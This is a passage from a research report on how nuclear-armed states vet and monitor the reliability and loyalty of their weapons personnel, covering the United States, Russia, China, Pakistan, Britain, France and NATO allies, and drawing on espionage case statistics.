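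None of the officers who cheated needed to do so to pass, according to a 2015 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Lieutenant General James Holmes, who wrote a 268-page report on the missile crews for the Air Force, concluded that senior leaders had demanded a "zero defect" culture that nobody could achieve, and that the demand had lowered morale and encouraged dishonesty. The Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force seeks less perfection in its nuclear missile corps* describes his findings.

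The case shows that peer observation can fail when colleagues share a secret, because the people best placed to report it also have something to lose. The same problem could arise if several members of a crew belonged to the same extremist chat group. If only one officer were being groomed, his crewmates would have no secret of their own to protect and might be quicker to speak up, provided they understood what they were seeing.

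The Air Force also decertifies people for poor work. It temporarily decertified 19 officers at Minot, a North Dakota base, after they did badly in an inspection, according to Exchange Monitor's *Air Force Undergoing Root Cause Analysis of Nuclear Performance Issues*. Fox News' *Key findings in AP nuclear missile corps probe* describes three airmen who lost their certification for more than a year after damaging a Minuteman III missile in its silo while looking for a fault. These decisions may have been more about competence than reliability. They show that the Air Force can act firmly after a visible mistake, which makes the long silences at Bangor and Malmstrom more striking.

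### What missile crews told researchers

Researchers have also asked the crews directly. Between December 2012 and February 2013, RAND, a research organization that often works for the Pentagon, studied the Twentieth Air Force, which runs the land-based missiles. RAND held focus groups with airmen and their spouses and gave them short questionnaires, according to the page for its report *Identifying Key Workplace Stressors Affecting Twentieth Air Force*.

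The airmen rated their jobs as stressful and complained about staffing levels, leadership, organizational culture and equipment. Many airmen and spouses were unhappy about living at isolated bases, and they compared shifts at the even more remote missile sites to a deployment.

The study attracted attention because the Associated Press obtained a draft. Its questionnaire measured burnout, a mixture of exhaustion, cynicism and a feeling of being ineffective, on a scale where an average score of 4 or more counts as burnout. Thirteen launch officers volunteered and averaged 4.4. A group of 20 junior enlisted guards had the same average, according to the Washington Examiner. One participant said of the work, "We just don't want to get in trouble."

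The reasons they gave for their stress included having too little say over their work, frequent inspections and unpredictable schedules. Missile officers also doubted the Air Force's commitment to the nuclear mission, according to Fox News' *A summary of highlights from RAND survey*. The draft also showed that the missile force had more than twice the court-martial rate of the Air Force as a whole in 2011 and 2012, with signs of wider problems, including sexual assault and domestic violence, according to the Associated Press' *Nuke missile troubles run deep; study finds job “burnout” among launch officers* (2013).

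The burnout scores come from thirteen volunteers, who can't represent all launch officers, and tired, angry people may have been more willing to volunteer. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported at the time that an Air Force spokesman called the RAND study useful but said commanders should weigh it against much larger surveys, one of which had more than 3,500 participants. RAND spoke to about 100 airmen in all. Senior officers were also more positive in public. A few months after the RAND interviews, Harencak described the morale of missile crews as "exceedingly good".

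But other evidence makes the complaints hard to dismiss. In June 2013 senior leaders of the missile wing at Minot sent an email that revealed widespread dissatisfaction among its officers. The general in charge of US Strategic Command then ordered an inquiry into the causes of the crews' poor morale and performance. The Defense Science Board thought morale had improved since 2010, but it put retention at Minot at 48 percent among missile maintenance staff and 32 percent among security forces. Turnover on that scale is bad for continuing evaluation, because new colleagues don't know how an officer normally behaves.

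The 2014 reviewers found problems with morale and leadership across the nuclear forces. Officials told GAO they expected measurable improvement to take about three years, and carrying out most of the recommendations and checking their effects to take fifteen. By April 2017 the Pentagon had completed 77 of 247 tasks.

The unhappiness has causes that no reform of PRP could remove. Missile crews had an obvious enemy during the Cold War, but according to the *Bulletin* article, the Air Force has struggled to convince young officers that the job matters since the Soviet Union collapsed. The work is also isolating. Abrams estimated in 1986 that a launch officer spent up to a year of a four-year tour in an underground control center. He cites an experiment in which military men became more bored, irritable, depressed and hostile over 105 days of group isolation. Between 1968 and 1973, submariners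 had twice the rate of neuropsychiatric illness of a comparison group on surface ships.

An officer who is bored, lonely and a long drive from old friends has more reason than most to welcome a new one, and may not ask many questions about them. It is plausible that burnout makes officers vulnerable to manipulation, but none of these researchers asked the crews about online contacts or tried to measure whether unhappy officers were easier to influence.

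### Why grievance is a poor guide

Grievance is among the motives of real spies, and a certifying official could reasonably pay more attention to officers who have become bitter. But low morale has been common in the missile force and betrayal is very rare, so the surveys are a poor way to identify suspects.

As an invented example, suppose that a third of the 10,603 people in PRP at the end of 2016, about 3,500, were burned out. Suppose also that a hostile group was manipulating five people in the program, all of them burned out. An official who investigated every burned-out person would find all five, but he would also investigate roughly 3,500 people who had done nothing wrong. Burned-out people would be three times as likely to be manipulated as people in the program overall, about 1 in 700 compared with 1 in 2,100, but burnout would still be almost useless for deciding whom to suspend.

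The real numbers would probably be worse, because some manipulated people would be content and would not show up as burned out. If commanders began treating complaints about the job as a sign of disloyalty, airmen who already saw PRP as a threat to their careers would stop complaining where a commander could hear them.

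## Loyalty vetting in Russian and Chinese nuclear forces

PRP leaves most questions about a person's beliefs to the clearance process, while the Russian and Chinese armed forces try to shape their officers' beliefs and check that the officers hold them. Outsiders know much less about these methods than about PRP, whose manual is public. The evidence comes mainly from Chinese official announcements, one Russian deserter and foreign scholars. The announcements reliably show what the government accuses someone of, but not whether he did it. The deserter knows the daily routine but may want to discredit the service he left. The scholars can compare many sources, but few have seen the checks themselves.

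### A Russian guard officer's account

In the BBC's 2024 article *Russian deserter reveals war secrets of guarding nuclear base*, a former Russian officer, whom the BBC calls Anton, described serving in the rapid-reaction force that guarded the weapons at a nuclear base. He showed the reporter documents that confirmed his unit, rank and base, but the BBC could not verify everything he described, and his account of the screening is uncorroborated. The Russian embassy in London did not respond.

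According to Anton, selection is very strict and the base takes only professional soldiers, not conscripts. He said there were "constant checks and lie-detector tests for everyone". The pay is much higher than elsewhere in the army. Anton had to make sure his soldiers did not bring phones onto the base, and anyone who wanted a visit from their parents had to apply to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, three months ahead.

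Anton did not say what the examiners ask or who judges the results. He no longer speaks to his friends at the base, because they must take lie-detector tests and any contact with him could lead to a criminal case. The soldiers evidently expect questions about whom they know. In the US program, only people in certain command and control positions face random polygraphs. A test that asked every guard about new acquaintances might reveal an online friend whom the guard considered harmless, but its success would depend as much on whether the examiner looked into that friend as on the polygraph itself.

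The phone ban would also stop a guard from talking to a chatbot or a fake online friend while on the base, though not while on leave. But the isolation also limited what guards could learn about the outside world. Anton says that when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the base went on full combat alert and his unit was shut inside with only state television for news. "I didn't really know what it all meant," he said. "I automatically carried out my duties." A nuclear force needs people who carry out their duties, but someone who does so automatically, with a single source of news, is badly placed to notice that he has been misinformed.

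Shortly after the invasion, Anton's superiors ordered him to lecture his troops from written guidelines that, as he tells it, described Ukrainian civilians as combatants who should be destroyed. He refused, and senior officers transferred him to an ordinary assault brigade bound for the front. He then signed a statement refusing to fight, the authorities opened a criminal case, and he fled abroad with the help of a volunteer group. He thinks the FSB would have stopped him if he had run from the nuclear base, and that the security system lost track of him because of the transfer.

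The screening worked in the narrow sense that an officer who rejected the official view lost his access to nuclear weapons. Nobody had to detect his dissent, because he openly refused to give a lecture teaching soldiers that killing civilians was right. Any officer who agreed to give it presumably kept his post. Loyalty vetting compares a person's beliefs with the state's, so it can detect radicalization only when it leads away from the official line.

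Another Russian case comes from outside the nuclear forces. Gleb Karakulov, an officer who set up secure communications for President Putin, defected. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘He’s a war criminal’* (2023), he said he was morally opposed to the invasion of Ukraine and afraid of dying in it. His vetting must have been thorough, but it could hardly have tested how he would react to a war that had not started.

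### Priests in the missile forces

Soviet units had political officers who looked after the soldiers' ideology. Dmitry Adamsky, a scholar at an Israeli university, considers the Orthodox priests now working in Russia's nuclear forces "almost equivalent to Soviet-era political officers" because they do so much to foster patriotism, morale and human reliability. According to his *Introduction for Russian Nuclear Orthodoxy*, priests work throughout the chain of command and accompany crews on operational missions, including underwater. Mobile churches travel with intercontinental missiles, and bomber crews take icons into the cockpit.

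Berls (2019), who reviewed Adamsky's book for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, agrees that priests have taken over the political officers' role "to some extent" and adds that they monitor the troops' spiritual purity. A reviewer for War on the Rocks praises Adamsky's sources but introduces the book's larger implications with the words "if his analysis is correct".

Priests, icons and portable churches are easy to observe, so Adamsky's evidence for their presence in Russia's nuclear forces is strong. It is much harder to know whether they make anyone more reliable. A review that Russia Matters published and Johnson's Russia List reproduced highlights his suggestion that religious belief may make missile officers more likely to obey an order to launch. No crew has ever received such an order in war, so his suggestion remains a reasonable guess.

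A priest might help an officer who is being groomed. A lonely submariner may tell a chaplain who sails with the crew things that he would never tell his captain. It is unclear whether the chaplain would pass them on, because the Orthodox Church treats confession as secret.

Adamsky also expects that being Orthodox may become a "promotion multiplier" in the nuclear establishment, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Orthodoxy Shaping Moscow's Nuclear Policies*. If so, ambitious officers will have a reason to attend services whatever they believe, and commanders will learn very little from their attendance. The article also raises the prospect of commanders choosing Orthodox soldiers, which would matter a great deal in a country with a large and growing Muslim population. A loyal Muslim officer whose career stalled for that reason would have a grievance that a recruiter could use.

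### Commissars in China's Rocket Force

The Rocket Force controls China's ballistic missiles, including its land-based nuclear ones. Like the rest of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), it owes its loyalty to the Communist Party, not to the state.

The PLA has two career tracks, according to *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (2026) by Lin, Hart and colleagues, who work with the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Officers on the operational track train and fight. Those on the political track include the commissars, who work alongside commanders, usually at the same grade and rank, to make sure that units follow the party's ideology and directives.

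PRP has no commissars. An American certifying official is typically the unit's commander, who judges reliability on top of all his other work. A commissar's main job is to monitor loyalty, and he has enough rank to disagree with the commander. If a launch officer began telling his crewmates that the government was illegitimate, the commissar could look into it without first finding a debt or a diagnosis.

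Zhang Shengmin's career shows what political work in China's missile force can involve. He began in an artillery unit, was a platoon commander for a time and then moved into political work. In 2012, in the Second Artillery Corps, as the Rocket Force was then called, he introduced 16 rules on what party cadres could say. These details are second-hand, from UA.News' *Zhang Shengmin joins Chinese Communist Party Politburo*, a Ukrainian summary of a Japan Times report. Zhang is now the only general left on the Central Military Commission, the body through which Xi Jinping commands the armed forces, and the Japan Times expects him to help vet candidates for senior commands.

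Rules on speech make officers' beliefs harder to judge. Officers who follow the rules will sound alike whether or not they have doubts, and their colleagues won't hear any doubts to report.

These sources describe the most senior officers. Lin and colleagues limited their database to generals and lieutenant generals because too little public information exists about lower ranks. They had to infer many of the removals from officers' absence at important meetings. Research on missing generals can't show how the Rocket Force chooses young launch officers, what psychological tests they take or how often they retake them.

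### The purges since 2023

The latest wave of purges began in the Rocket Force. In the summer of 2023 China suddenly replaced the force's commanders, and at the end of that year the national legislature removed nine senior military figures, including former Rocket Force commanders and procurement officers. Fakti.bg's *Purge in Beijing! China removes two of its top generals*, a Bulgarian report based on Reuters, gives this sequence. By February 2026, according to Lin and colleagues, China had officially purged all four of the force's past commanders. They regard a corruption inquiry into the force's procurement since the branch was created in 2015 as a major cause.

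The evidence for some of the more colorful claims is weaker. NDTV's *Behind China's Military Purge* repeats a 2024 Bloomberg report that US intelligence had found missiles filled with water instead of fuel and silo lids that would have hindered a launch. The claims reached the public through unnamed officials of a rival government, and the report did not specify the missile type.

The table lists four cases and the official accusations in each. Lin and colleagues also list He Weidong, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, among the purged generals.

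| Officer | Position | Outcome | Accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei Fenghe | Former Rocket Force commander; defense minister 2018–2023 | Suspended death sentence, May 2026 | Taking bribes; collapse of faith |
| Li Shangfu | Former head of equipment procurement; defense minister in 2023 | Suspended death sentence, May 2026 | Taking and offering bribes |
| Zhang Youxia | Vice chairman, Central Military Commission | Expelled from the military and the party, 2026 | Disloyalty, forming cliques, taking bribes for promotions |
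| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the Joint Staff Department | Expelled from the military and the party, 2026 | The same as Zhang Youxia |

*China gives suspended death sentences to two former defense ministers* (Jiang, 2026) reports that both sentences will become life imprisonment without parole after two years. The wording about Wei's faith comes from LatestLY's *China Sentences Former Defence Ministers Wei Fenghe and Li Shangfu to Death*, which the site labels as needing further research. The charges against Zhang and Liu are in *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), the September 21 text from the state news agency Xinhua. NDTV also mentions reports that Zhang leaked nuclear weapons data to the United States, but the Xinhua text contains no such charge, and there is not enough evidence to count him as a recruited insider.

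On October 29, 2026 the party's Central Committee confirmed 33 expulsions, including those of Zhang and Liu, according to Business Today's *China's Communist Party expels 33 senior officials*. The military commission, which normally has seven members, is down to Xi and Zhang Shengmin. ANI's *CCP expels 33 Central Committee members as Xi Jinping's purge deepens* also lists Yu Jianfeng, former chairman of the China National Nuclear Corporation, among the 33, but it relies on the Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly hostile to the party.

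The Central Committee declared that "serious dangers hidden within the Party, the state, and the military have been removed", according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). Yet two months earlier the military had asked the public for tips about corruption in Rocket Force procurement, including purchases of food and medical equipment.

### What the purges say about vetting

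A party that examines loyalty so closely should be good at choosing loyal generals. Xi promoted 35 officers to three-star rank from 2020 onwards. According to Lin and colleagues, 32 of them appear to have come under investigation, and 29 are confirmed or potential purges. (A potential purge is often just an unexplained absence, so the true number may be lower.)

One explanation is that vetters missed years of bribery among some of the most closely watched people in China. Large sums of unexplained money are among the easier warning signs on the American list to spot. If vetters missed such sums in a general's case, they seem unlikely to notice a lieutenant's growing attachment to someone online.

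Alternatively, people may have known about the bribery and tolerated it until the leadership wanted the men removed. In that case the system detected the bribery but nobody acted on it, much as short-staffed American commanders kept guards on duty despite knowing of their problems.

The purges may also have been largely political. Lin and colleagues think corruption does not fully explain them. The official *PLA Daily* accused Zhang and Liu of undermining the system that gives Xi final authority over the military, according to The Irish Times' *Top Chinese general investigated for corruption amid escalation of military purge* (2026). If their real offense was building a following, "disloyal" means that Xi no longer trusted them, which is little evidence of whether they would have misused a nuclear weapon.

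The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, and they may all be partly true. CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* describes its experts' understanding of events as "at best partial". Procurement scandals also don't prove that the Rocket Force vets its launch crews badly, since a lieutenant in a silo doesn't control contracts.

More tellingly, the purges reached the people responsible for checking loyalty. The party expelled Miao Hua, who ran the military's Political Work Department, and a colleague there, He Hongjun. The commission that investigates misconduct in the armed forces also lost two leaders. In every service, at least one political commissar has been purged or is under investigation. Like peer observation at Malmstrom, loyalty vetting can fail because the people who are supposed to report misconduct are complicit in it.

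### Belief, fear and manipulation

The best argument for loyalty vetting is that it examines officers' beliefs, which PRP barely does. A commissar or political officer can ask officers every month what they think about the state, the war and the mission. This could catch an officer whom an extremist movement was slowly winning over, especially early on, when people often still argue openly for their new beliefs. PRP would depend on a supervisor deciding that such talk was worth reporting.

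Officers will be candid only if it is reasonably safe. Under PRP rules, losing certification is not a punishment, but many airmen still feared for their careers. Anton's open objection led to a posting to the front and a criminal case. In China, the party's disciplinary bodies punished 983,000 people in 2025, nearly 1 percent of the membership, according to The Irish Times. Most of them presumably had nothing to do with missiles, but punishment on that scale could still discourage missile officers from speaking openly.

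Thomas Christensen, one of the CSIS experts, fears that newly promoted Chinese commanders won't pass bad news upwards because they are afraid of sharing their predecessors' fate, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. He was discussing the advice Xi would get about Taiwan. The same fear could discourage commissars lower down from reporting that an officer has absorbed hostile ideas, since the report would also show that their own political work had failed.

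Fear of punishment would do the most damage in cases of grooming. Suppose a communicator in either country realizes after six months that her online friend has been collecting details about her unit. An American in her position might lose her job if she reported it, but the rules would count her good faith in her favor. If the Russian or Chinese communicator expects prison, she has a strong reason to keep quiet. The friend could then use her silence to threaten her, which would make her easy to recruit.

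Loyalty vetting adds almost no protection against deception. A warning officer who believes a false report of an attack can be entirely loyal and pass a polygraph. Vetting that rewards obedience might make deception easier if it drives out people who question what they are told, but nobody has shown that this happens in Russian or Chinese missile units. To find out, an outside researcher would need to know how often crews there question doubtful reports, and whether those who do are promoted or transferred.

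## Reliability programs in Pakistan, India, Britain and France

Pakistan combines the American approach with the Russian and Chinese one. Its military runs reliability programs modeled partly on PRP and also looks into its staff's religion and politics. Islamist militants have fought the Pakistani state for two decades, sometimes with help from inside the armed forces, so Pakistan's screeners have more reason than most to worry about radicalization. Nearly everything outsiders know about their methods comes from serving or former Pakistani officials, who have an interest in reassuring foreigners.

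### The Strategic Plans Division

The Strategic Plans Division (SPD), headed by a general, manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons from day to day. It serves the National Command Authority, the body of political and military leaders that decides how to use the weapons. Pakistan set up both after its 1998 nuclear tests.

Until then no single office supervised the nuclear program, and managers had no authority to question the scientists' motives, according to *Nuclear Security in Pakistan* (2009), by the former SPD official Feroz Khan. A. Q. Khan, who ran the main uranium enrichment laboratory, used this freedom to supply nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. He had also overseen his laboratory's security staff, and the most senior people in such organizations were exempt from screening, according to Clary's *Thinking about Pakistan's Nuclear Security in Peacetime, Crisis and War* (2010).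 Pakistan apparently ended the exemption after the scandal broke.

The SPD's security division guards the nuclear sites and screens the people who work there. *Building Confidence in Pakistan’s Nuclear Security* (Luongo and Salik, 2007) put its strength at 9,000 to 10,000. Naeem Salik is a retired brigadier who ran the SPD's arms control office, and Kenneth Luongo once advised the US energy secretary. Their later paper, *Challenges for Pakistan’s Nuclear Security*, written some months after militants attacked the Kamra air base in August 2012, put the figure at 20,000. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan’s Nuclear Weapons* (2016), a briefing for the US Congress, gives a more recent figure.

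| What | Figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| People working in the nuclear complex | About 70,000, including about 2,000 with "critical knowledge" | Khalid Kidwai, then head of the SPD, cited by Clary |
| Security division, 2007 | 9,000–10,000 | Luongo and Salik |
| Security division, after August 2012 | 20,000, with 28,000 planned | Salik and Luongo |
| Security and intelligence divisions together | More than 25,000 | Adil Sultan of the SPD, cited by the Congressional Research Service |
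| Lower-ranking military personnel who passed screening, as of 2002 | 5 percent | Clary |

The 5 percent pass rate is hard to reconcile with the other figures. If only one candidate in twenty passed, the SPD would have had to screen 400,000 people to fill 20,000 posts, and Feroz Khan puts the entire armed forces at about half a million. Either the rate applied only to a small group of sensitive jobs, or it rose as the force grew. Many of those who failed may have lacked the health or skill for the job, so the figure is a poor measure of how many the screeners rejected for their beliefs.

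The division first relied on retired soldiers. It now trains its own recruits at an academy, and Salik and Luongo expected these recruits to eventually replace most of the veterans. Young recruits have shorter records to check, so monitoring them after they join matters more.

### Who checks, and how often

Luongo and Salik write that anyone assigned to a sensitive task needs clearance from four organizations: Inter-Services Intelligence (the military's main spy agency), Military Intelligence, the civilian Intelligence Bureau and the SPD itself. They look into the person's family, education, political affiliations and "inclinations", and repeat the check every two years or when the person moves to another part of the program. They can also make random checks.

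Feroz Khan gives a different timetable, with annual, semiannual and quarterly reviews. Both could be right if the full background check comes every two years and lighter reviews fall in between, but neither account explains the difference. The sources also disagree about the programs' names. Pakistan borrowed the titles Personnel Reliability Program and Human Reliability Program from the United States. Feroz Khan and Clary assign the first to military staff and the second to civilians, while Hoodbhoy and Mian (2016), in *Securing Pakistan’s Nuclear Arsenal*, reverse them. The discrepancy matters little, because Feroz Khan describes the two programs as identical, but it shows how little outsiders can check.

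He also describes a system for tracking the movements of all officials, and counterintelligence teams that act as the SPD's daily "eyes and ears". These teams would be less likely than an officer's own colleagues to keep quiet out of friendship, and they can report an officer without losing someone from their own shift. But because they watch from outside, they are less likely than a crewmate to notice that someone has stopped sleeping or joking.

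Tracking officers' movements would help against a recruiter who has to meet his target in person, but much less against an online friend, whom an officer can talk to without leaving his quarters.

### Questions about faith

Applicants for jobs in the nuclear weapons complex have reportedly had to answer questions about their religious lives. Hoodbhoy and Mian, two physicists who have long criticized Pakistan's nuclear program, list five items:

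- the applicant's sect within Sunni Islam
- the name of his spiritual guide, if he has one
- the mosque where he prays on Fridays, and its prayer leader
- how many times a day he prays
- whether he belongs to a religious party

The evidence for the list is weaker than for the clearance procedure, because the two physicists introduce the list with "It is said", while a former SPD official has described the procedure under his own name. The physicists add that Shias seem to have to use an "any other" column, and that this may discourage them from applying. If so, the question discourages people with particular reason to fear Sunni militants, many of whom regard Shias as heretics.

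SPD officials say they are looking for extremism, not piety. "We don't mind people being religious," one two-star general told the Wall Street Journal in 2007, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. Feroz Khan told the Journal that the system could tell a fundamentalist from someone who was simply pious. Officials gave the example of an employee who had handed out pamphlets for an ultraconservative Islamic party and urged colleagues to join him at its rallies. The SPD removed him, although he had broken no law.

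That case would have been harder for an American certifying official, who would have had to persuade a reviewing official that lawful campaigning was a reason to lose confidence in the man. The SPD seems to have more freedom to act on a person's beliefs, so it can act earlier.

Hoodbhoy and Mian doubt that anyone can reliably tell a devout, law-abiding conservative from a man who thinks his faith justifies violence. Long beards and prayer marks on the forehead are now common in the nuclear institutions, and an extremist who wants to stay can hide his views. They argue that no questionnaire could separate the two men, and they are surely right, because both could give the same honest answers. The pamphlet case is better evidence for the SPD, since colleagues or informers evidently saw what the man was doing. But he was recruiting openly at work, and almost any screening program would have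 noticed him.

The five questions also depend on a person learning his religion from a teacher and a mosque that investigators can visit. A guard who had picked up extreme views from an online preacher or long conversations with an AI system could answer all five truthfully without raising concern.

### The evidence of infiltration

The case that most alarmed foreign governments involved two retired scientists from the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudhry Abdul Majeed. In August 2001 they met Osama bin Laden and his deputy in Afghanistan. According to the Congressional Research Service, they discussed what a nuclear weapons program needs, details of bomb design, and devices for scattering radioactive material. Luongo and Salik report that the two men admitted the conversations but denied giving away anything sensitive. Outsiders know little about how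 much help they gave.

Mahmood's superiors demoted him in 1999, partly because of his radicalism. He then took early retirement and founded a charity, through which he dealt with al-Qaeda. He still had his nuclear knowledge, and two years after the demotion he was discussing bombs with bin Laden.

PRP has a similar limit, because a decertified person loses access to weapons but keeps what he knows. This matters most for scientists and others with technical knowledge, whereas a launch officer becomes much less useful to an outsider once he loses his post.

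Pakistan acted against the two men only after the United States briefed its government. It questioned them and put them under house arrest in 2002, but brought no criminal charges. In *Two Worrisome Cases*, Mowatt-Larssen (2009), a former intelligence chief at the US Department of Energy, considered what would probably have happened if the United States had not intervened, and asked whether Pakistani authorities would catch the next threat in time.

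Pakistan has since tried to close the gap with a 2010 law that lets the SPD investigate suspicious conduct and provides for up to 25 years in prison for leaking secrets. The law covers retired as well as serving staff. Luongo and Salik had warned in 2007 that keeping track of former scientists would get harder as more of them left the program.

The armed forces have had more cases, and Hoodbhoy and Mian list many of them.

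| Year | Case |
|---|---|
| 1995 | Authorities arrest Major General Zahirul Islam Abbasi and 38 other officers over a coup plot against Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto |
| 2003 | Army and air force personnel try twice to kill President Pervez Musharraf |
| 2009 | Authorities arrest Colonel Shahid Bashir, a former air base commander, for leaking sensitive information to Hizb ut-Tahrir |
| 2011 | Militants attack the Mehran naval base in Karachi; naval officials tell a parliamentary committee that insiders took part |
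| 2012 | A court-martial convicts Brigadier Ali Khan and four other officers over links to Hizb ut-Tahrir |

Hizb ut-Tahrir is a movement that wants to unite Muslims under a single Islamic state, beginning in Pakistan. The charges against Ali Khan included trying to incite a mutiny and planning an attack on army headquarters. His family had served in the military for three generations and he reportedly had a strong professional record, both of which would have counted in his favor in a background check.

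At Mehran, the attackers entered through a blind spot in the base's cameras and held off hundreds of troops for 18 hours. The authorities later arrested a former navy commando and his brother. The insiders seem to have provided information about the base's layout, which may also be what a groomed officer would be most likely to give away. He might mention a broken camera while chatting with a friend about work, without realizing why it mattered.

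Like Abrams's cases from Bangor, the list can't show how common the problem was, but it includes a major general, a brigadier and a colonel, so the problem was not limited to discontented recruits. Hoodbhoy and Mian go further and describe "two armies", one loyal to the state and another, still without a leader, that wants to put the country under Islamic law. Several arrests over 17 years are not enough to establish that interpretation.

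### Whether nuclear weapons staff were involved

In no publicly known case has a serving Pakistani guard, custodian or launch officer misused a nuclear weapon or tried to hand one over. Mahmood and Majeed come closest, but they had retired. A. Q. Khan worked at the center of the weapons program, but he was selling technology and had not joined a militant movement. The SPD hasn't said what job the man with the pamphlets did, and nobody accused him of violence.

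Even Hoodbhoy and Mian, among the sternest critics of Pakistan's nuclear program, accept that there have been no reported attacks aimed at seizing a weapon from a nuclear site, and no credible evidence that militants have obtained weapons material. Salik and Luongo write that none of the military bases that were attacked held nuclear weapons or components. At Kamra in 2012, nine militants broke through the fence, but security forces killed them all before they got much farther.

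This is more reassuring about theft than about screening. Pakistan does not publish removal figures like the ones Abrams used, so outsiders probably would not know if the SPD had quietly dismissed a launch officer for extremism, or had failed to dismiss one it should have.

Other safeguards may also explain the good record. In peacetime, Pakistan keeps its warheads separate from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them, and may store the warheads in pieces. Current and former officials describe a two-person rule that becomes a three-person rule for some tasks. Under those conditions, a radicalized guard acting alone could do little, even if the SPD had screened him badly.

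Shorter-range weapons could weaken those protections. Rose Gottemoeller, a senior US arms control official, told senators in 2016 that battlefield nuclear weapons "cannot be made as secure" when troops deploy them. Hoodbhoy and Mian expect that the newer missiles may need to have their warheads fitted, and that junior commanders may need more authority over them in a crisis, which would make those commanders' state of mind matter much more.

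### What officials reply

Feroz Khan accepts some Western fears as valid, including theft, sabotage and collusion between insiders and outsiders. He dismisses as "totally misplaced" the idea that Pakistan's weapons could fall to the Taliban, since the army is far larger than the Taliban and the public has repeatedly rejected religious parties. He also argues that alarm can do harm, because Pakistani officials who believe Washington plans to seize the arsenal will spend their effort hiding it from Americans instead of looking for insider threats.

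That argument is reasonable, but it mostly addresses the fear of a Taliban conquest. The critics' stronger claim is that the SPD recruits from a military and a society where extreme views are widespread, and cannot seal itself off from them. Kidwai, who ran the SPD for its first 14 years, said in 2015 that Pakistan's weapons were "safe, secure and under complete institutional and professional control". In the same talk he said the SPD "is not an island" but part of the larger military. Hoodbhoy and Mian quote the second remark to support their case.

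American officials have mostly expressed public confidence in Pakistan's nuclear security. President Barack Obama did so in 2009, and in 2015 the US envoy Richard Olson told Congress that Pakistan had "specifically taken into account the insider threat". Admiral Mike Mullen, the top US military officer, was more guarded. He told senators in 2009 that "we're limited in what we actually know" about the arsenal, and that the reliability system had to keep improving, according to the Congressional Research Service.

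The Americans had helped to train Pakistani staff, so their confidence had some basis. But an SPD official called US access to the weapons facilities a "red line" that Pakistan would not cross. According to documents that the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden leaked, the US director of national intelligence counted the security of Pakistan's weapons among the most critical gaps in American knowledge. Washington also needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, which gave it a diplomatic reason to express confidence in public. Its statements are therefore weak evidence that the SPD could spot a manipulated officer.

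If the officials' accounts are accurate, Pakistan probably has a better chance than the United States of catching an officer whose new beliefs show in his politics or his choice of mosque. Its advantage shrinks if he keeps those beliefs to himself.

### India, Britain and France

India, Britain and France have published far less about the reliability of their nuclear staff than the United States has. India's Strategic Forces Command manages the country's nuclear weapons under a political council that the prime minister chairs. The government has not published a counterpart to the American manual, so outsiders don't know what conduct would disqualify an Indian missile officer from his post. This matters because strangers with fake online profiles have already approached Indian missile staff.

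Britain's published rules mainly concern security clearance. People who need regular, unsupervised access to Top Secret material must pass Developed Vetting, which includes a detailed questionnaire, checks on records and finances, and a long interview. It mainly tests whether someone can keep secrets, and it can miss people who can't, such as Edward Devenney, a Royal Navy submariner who tried to pass secrets to men he thought were Russian agents. British submarine crews can launch their missiles without a code from ashore. The Navy instead requires several crew members to act together, so the reliability of those few people matters a great deal.

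In France, a security service within the defense ministry investigates people who need clearance. A special gendarmerie unit helps the government keep control of the warheads and answers to the defense minister, not to the air force or navy commanders whose crews would use them. This gives the minister a second source of information if a commander is inclined to overlook a problem in his own unit. It is unclear how closely the gendarmes watch individual officers' behavior.

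### Allies with access to American weapons

Some NATO air forces train to deliver American nuclear bombs in wartime. Analysts widely believe that the United States stores such bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. According to the Department of the Air Force, the Pentagon requires such allies to run a program equivalent to PRP for access to the weapons, but not for access to American command and control systems.

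The ally runs the program itself, so a Belgian or Dutch commander would judge his own pilots. The clause does not define "equivalent". An allied program that copied the American suitability factors would also copy their gaps. Language could also matter, as could privacy law, since European employers are often less free to examine their staff's medical records and private lives.

Britain may come under the same rule. In June 2025 its government announced that it would buy F-35A aircraft and join NATO's nuclear mission, which would give British airmen access to American bombs.

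### Israel and North Korea

Almost nothing is public about how Israel and North Korea screen their nuclear personnel. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it has no public screening program. North Korea's government demands loyalty from everyone and publishes nothing reliable about how it chooses its missile crews.

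## Spies whom vetting had approved

Governments rarely discuss the people their screening wrongly approved, but espionage trials make some of these cases public. The best collection of cases is American and covers people with access to secrets of all kinds, most of whom had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. But most had passed the kind of background investigation that PRP relies on, so the cases show what these investigations can miss.

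### The American record

The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, a Pentagon office, has been collecting espionage cases for 30 years. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Herbig (2017) analyzed 209 Americans who spied or tried to. Nearly nine in ten cases involved what she calls classic espionage, which usually means passing government secrets to a foreign power. Most of the others involved illegally exporting military technology or secretly working for a foreign government.

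Of the 209 spies, 138 held a security clearance when they began spying, 62 did not, and the status of the other 9 is unknown. People without a clearance usually have little to betray, so these figures don't mean that holding one makes anyone more likely to spy. Of the 62 without a clearance, 21 relied on an accomplice who had access.

At least 120 of the 209 spies volunteered, 87 were recruited, and the files are unclear about the other two. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57 of the 87, friends recruited 22, and relatives recruited 8. In about a third of recruitments, then, the recruiter was someone the spy already trusted. A fake persona or an AI companion would first have to build that trust.

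The share of volunteers may be higher among known spies than among all spies, because volunteers are easier to catch. Many of them telephoned or walked into a foreign embassy, and the FBI watches the embassies that spies are most likely to approach. A spy recruited by a friend doesn't have to contact an embassy.

Herbig also recorded each person's motives, and many people had several. The table shows the share of people in each period who had each motive, calculated from her counts.

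| Motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 60% | 78% | 55% |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 25% | 24% | 45% |
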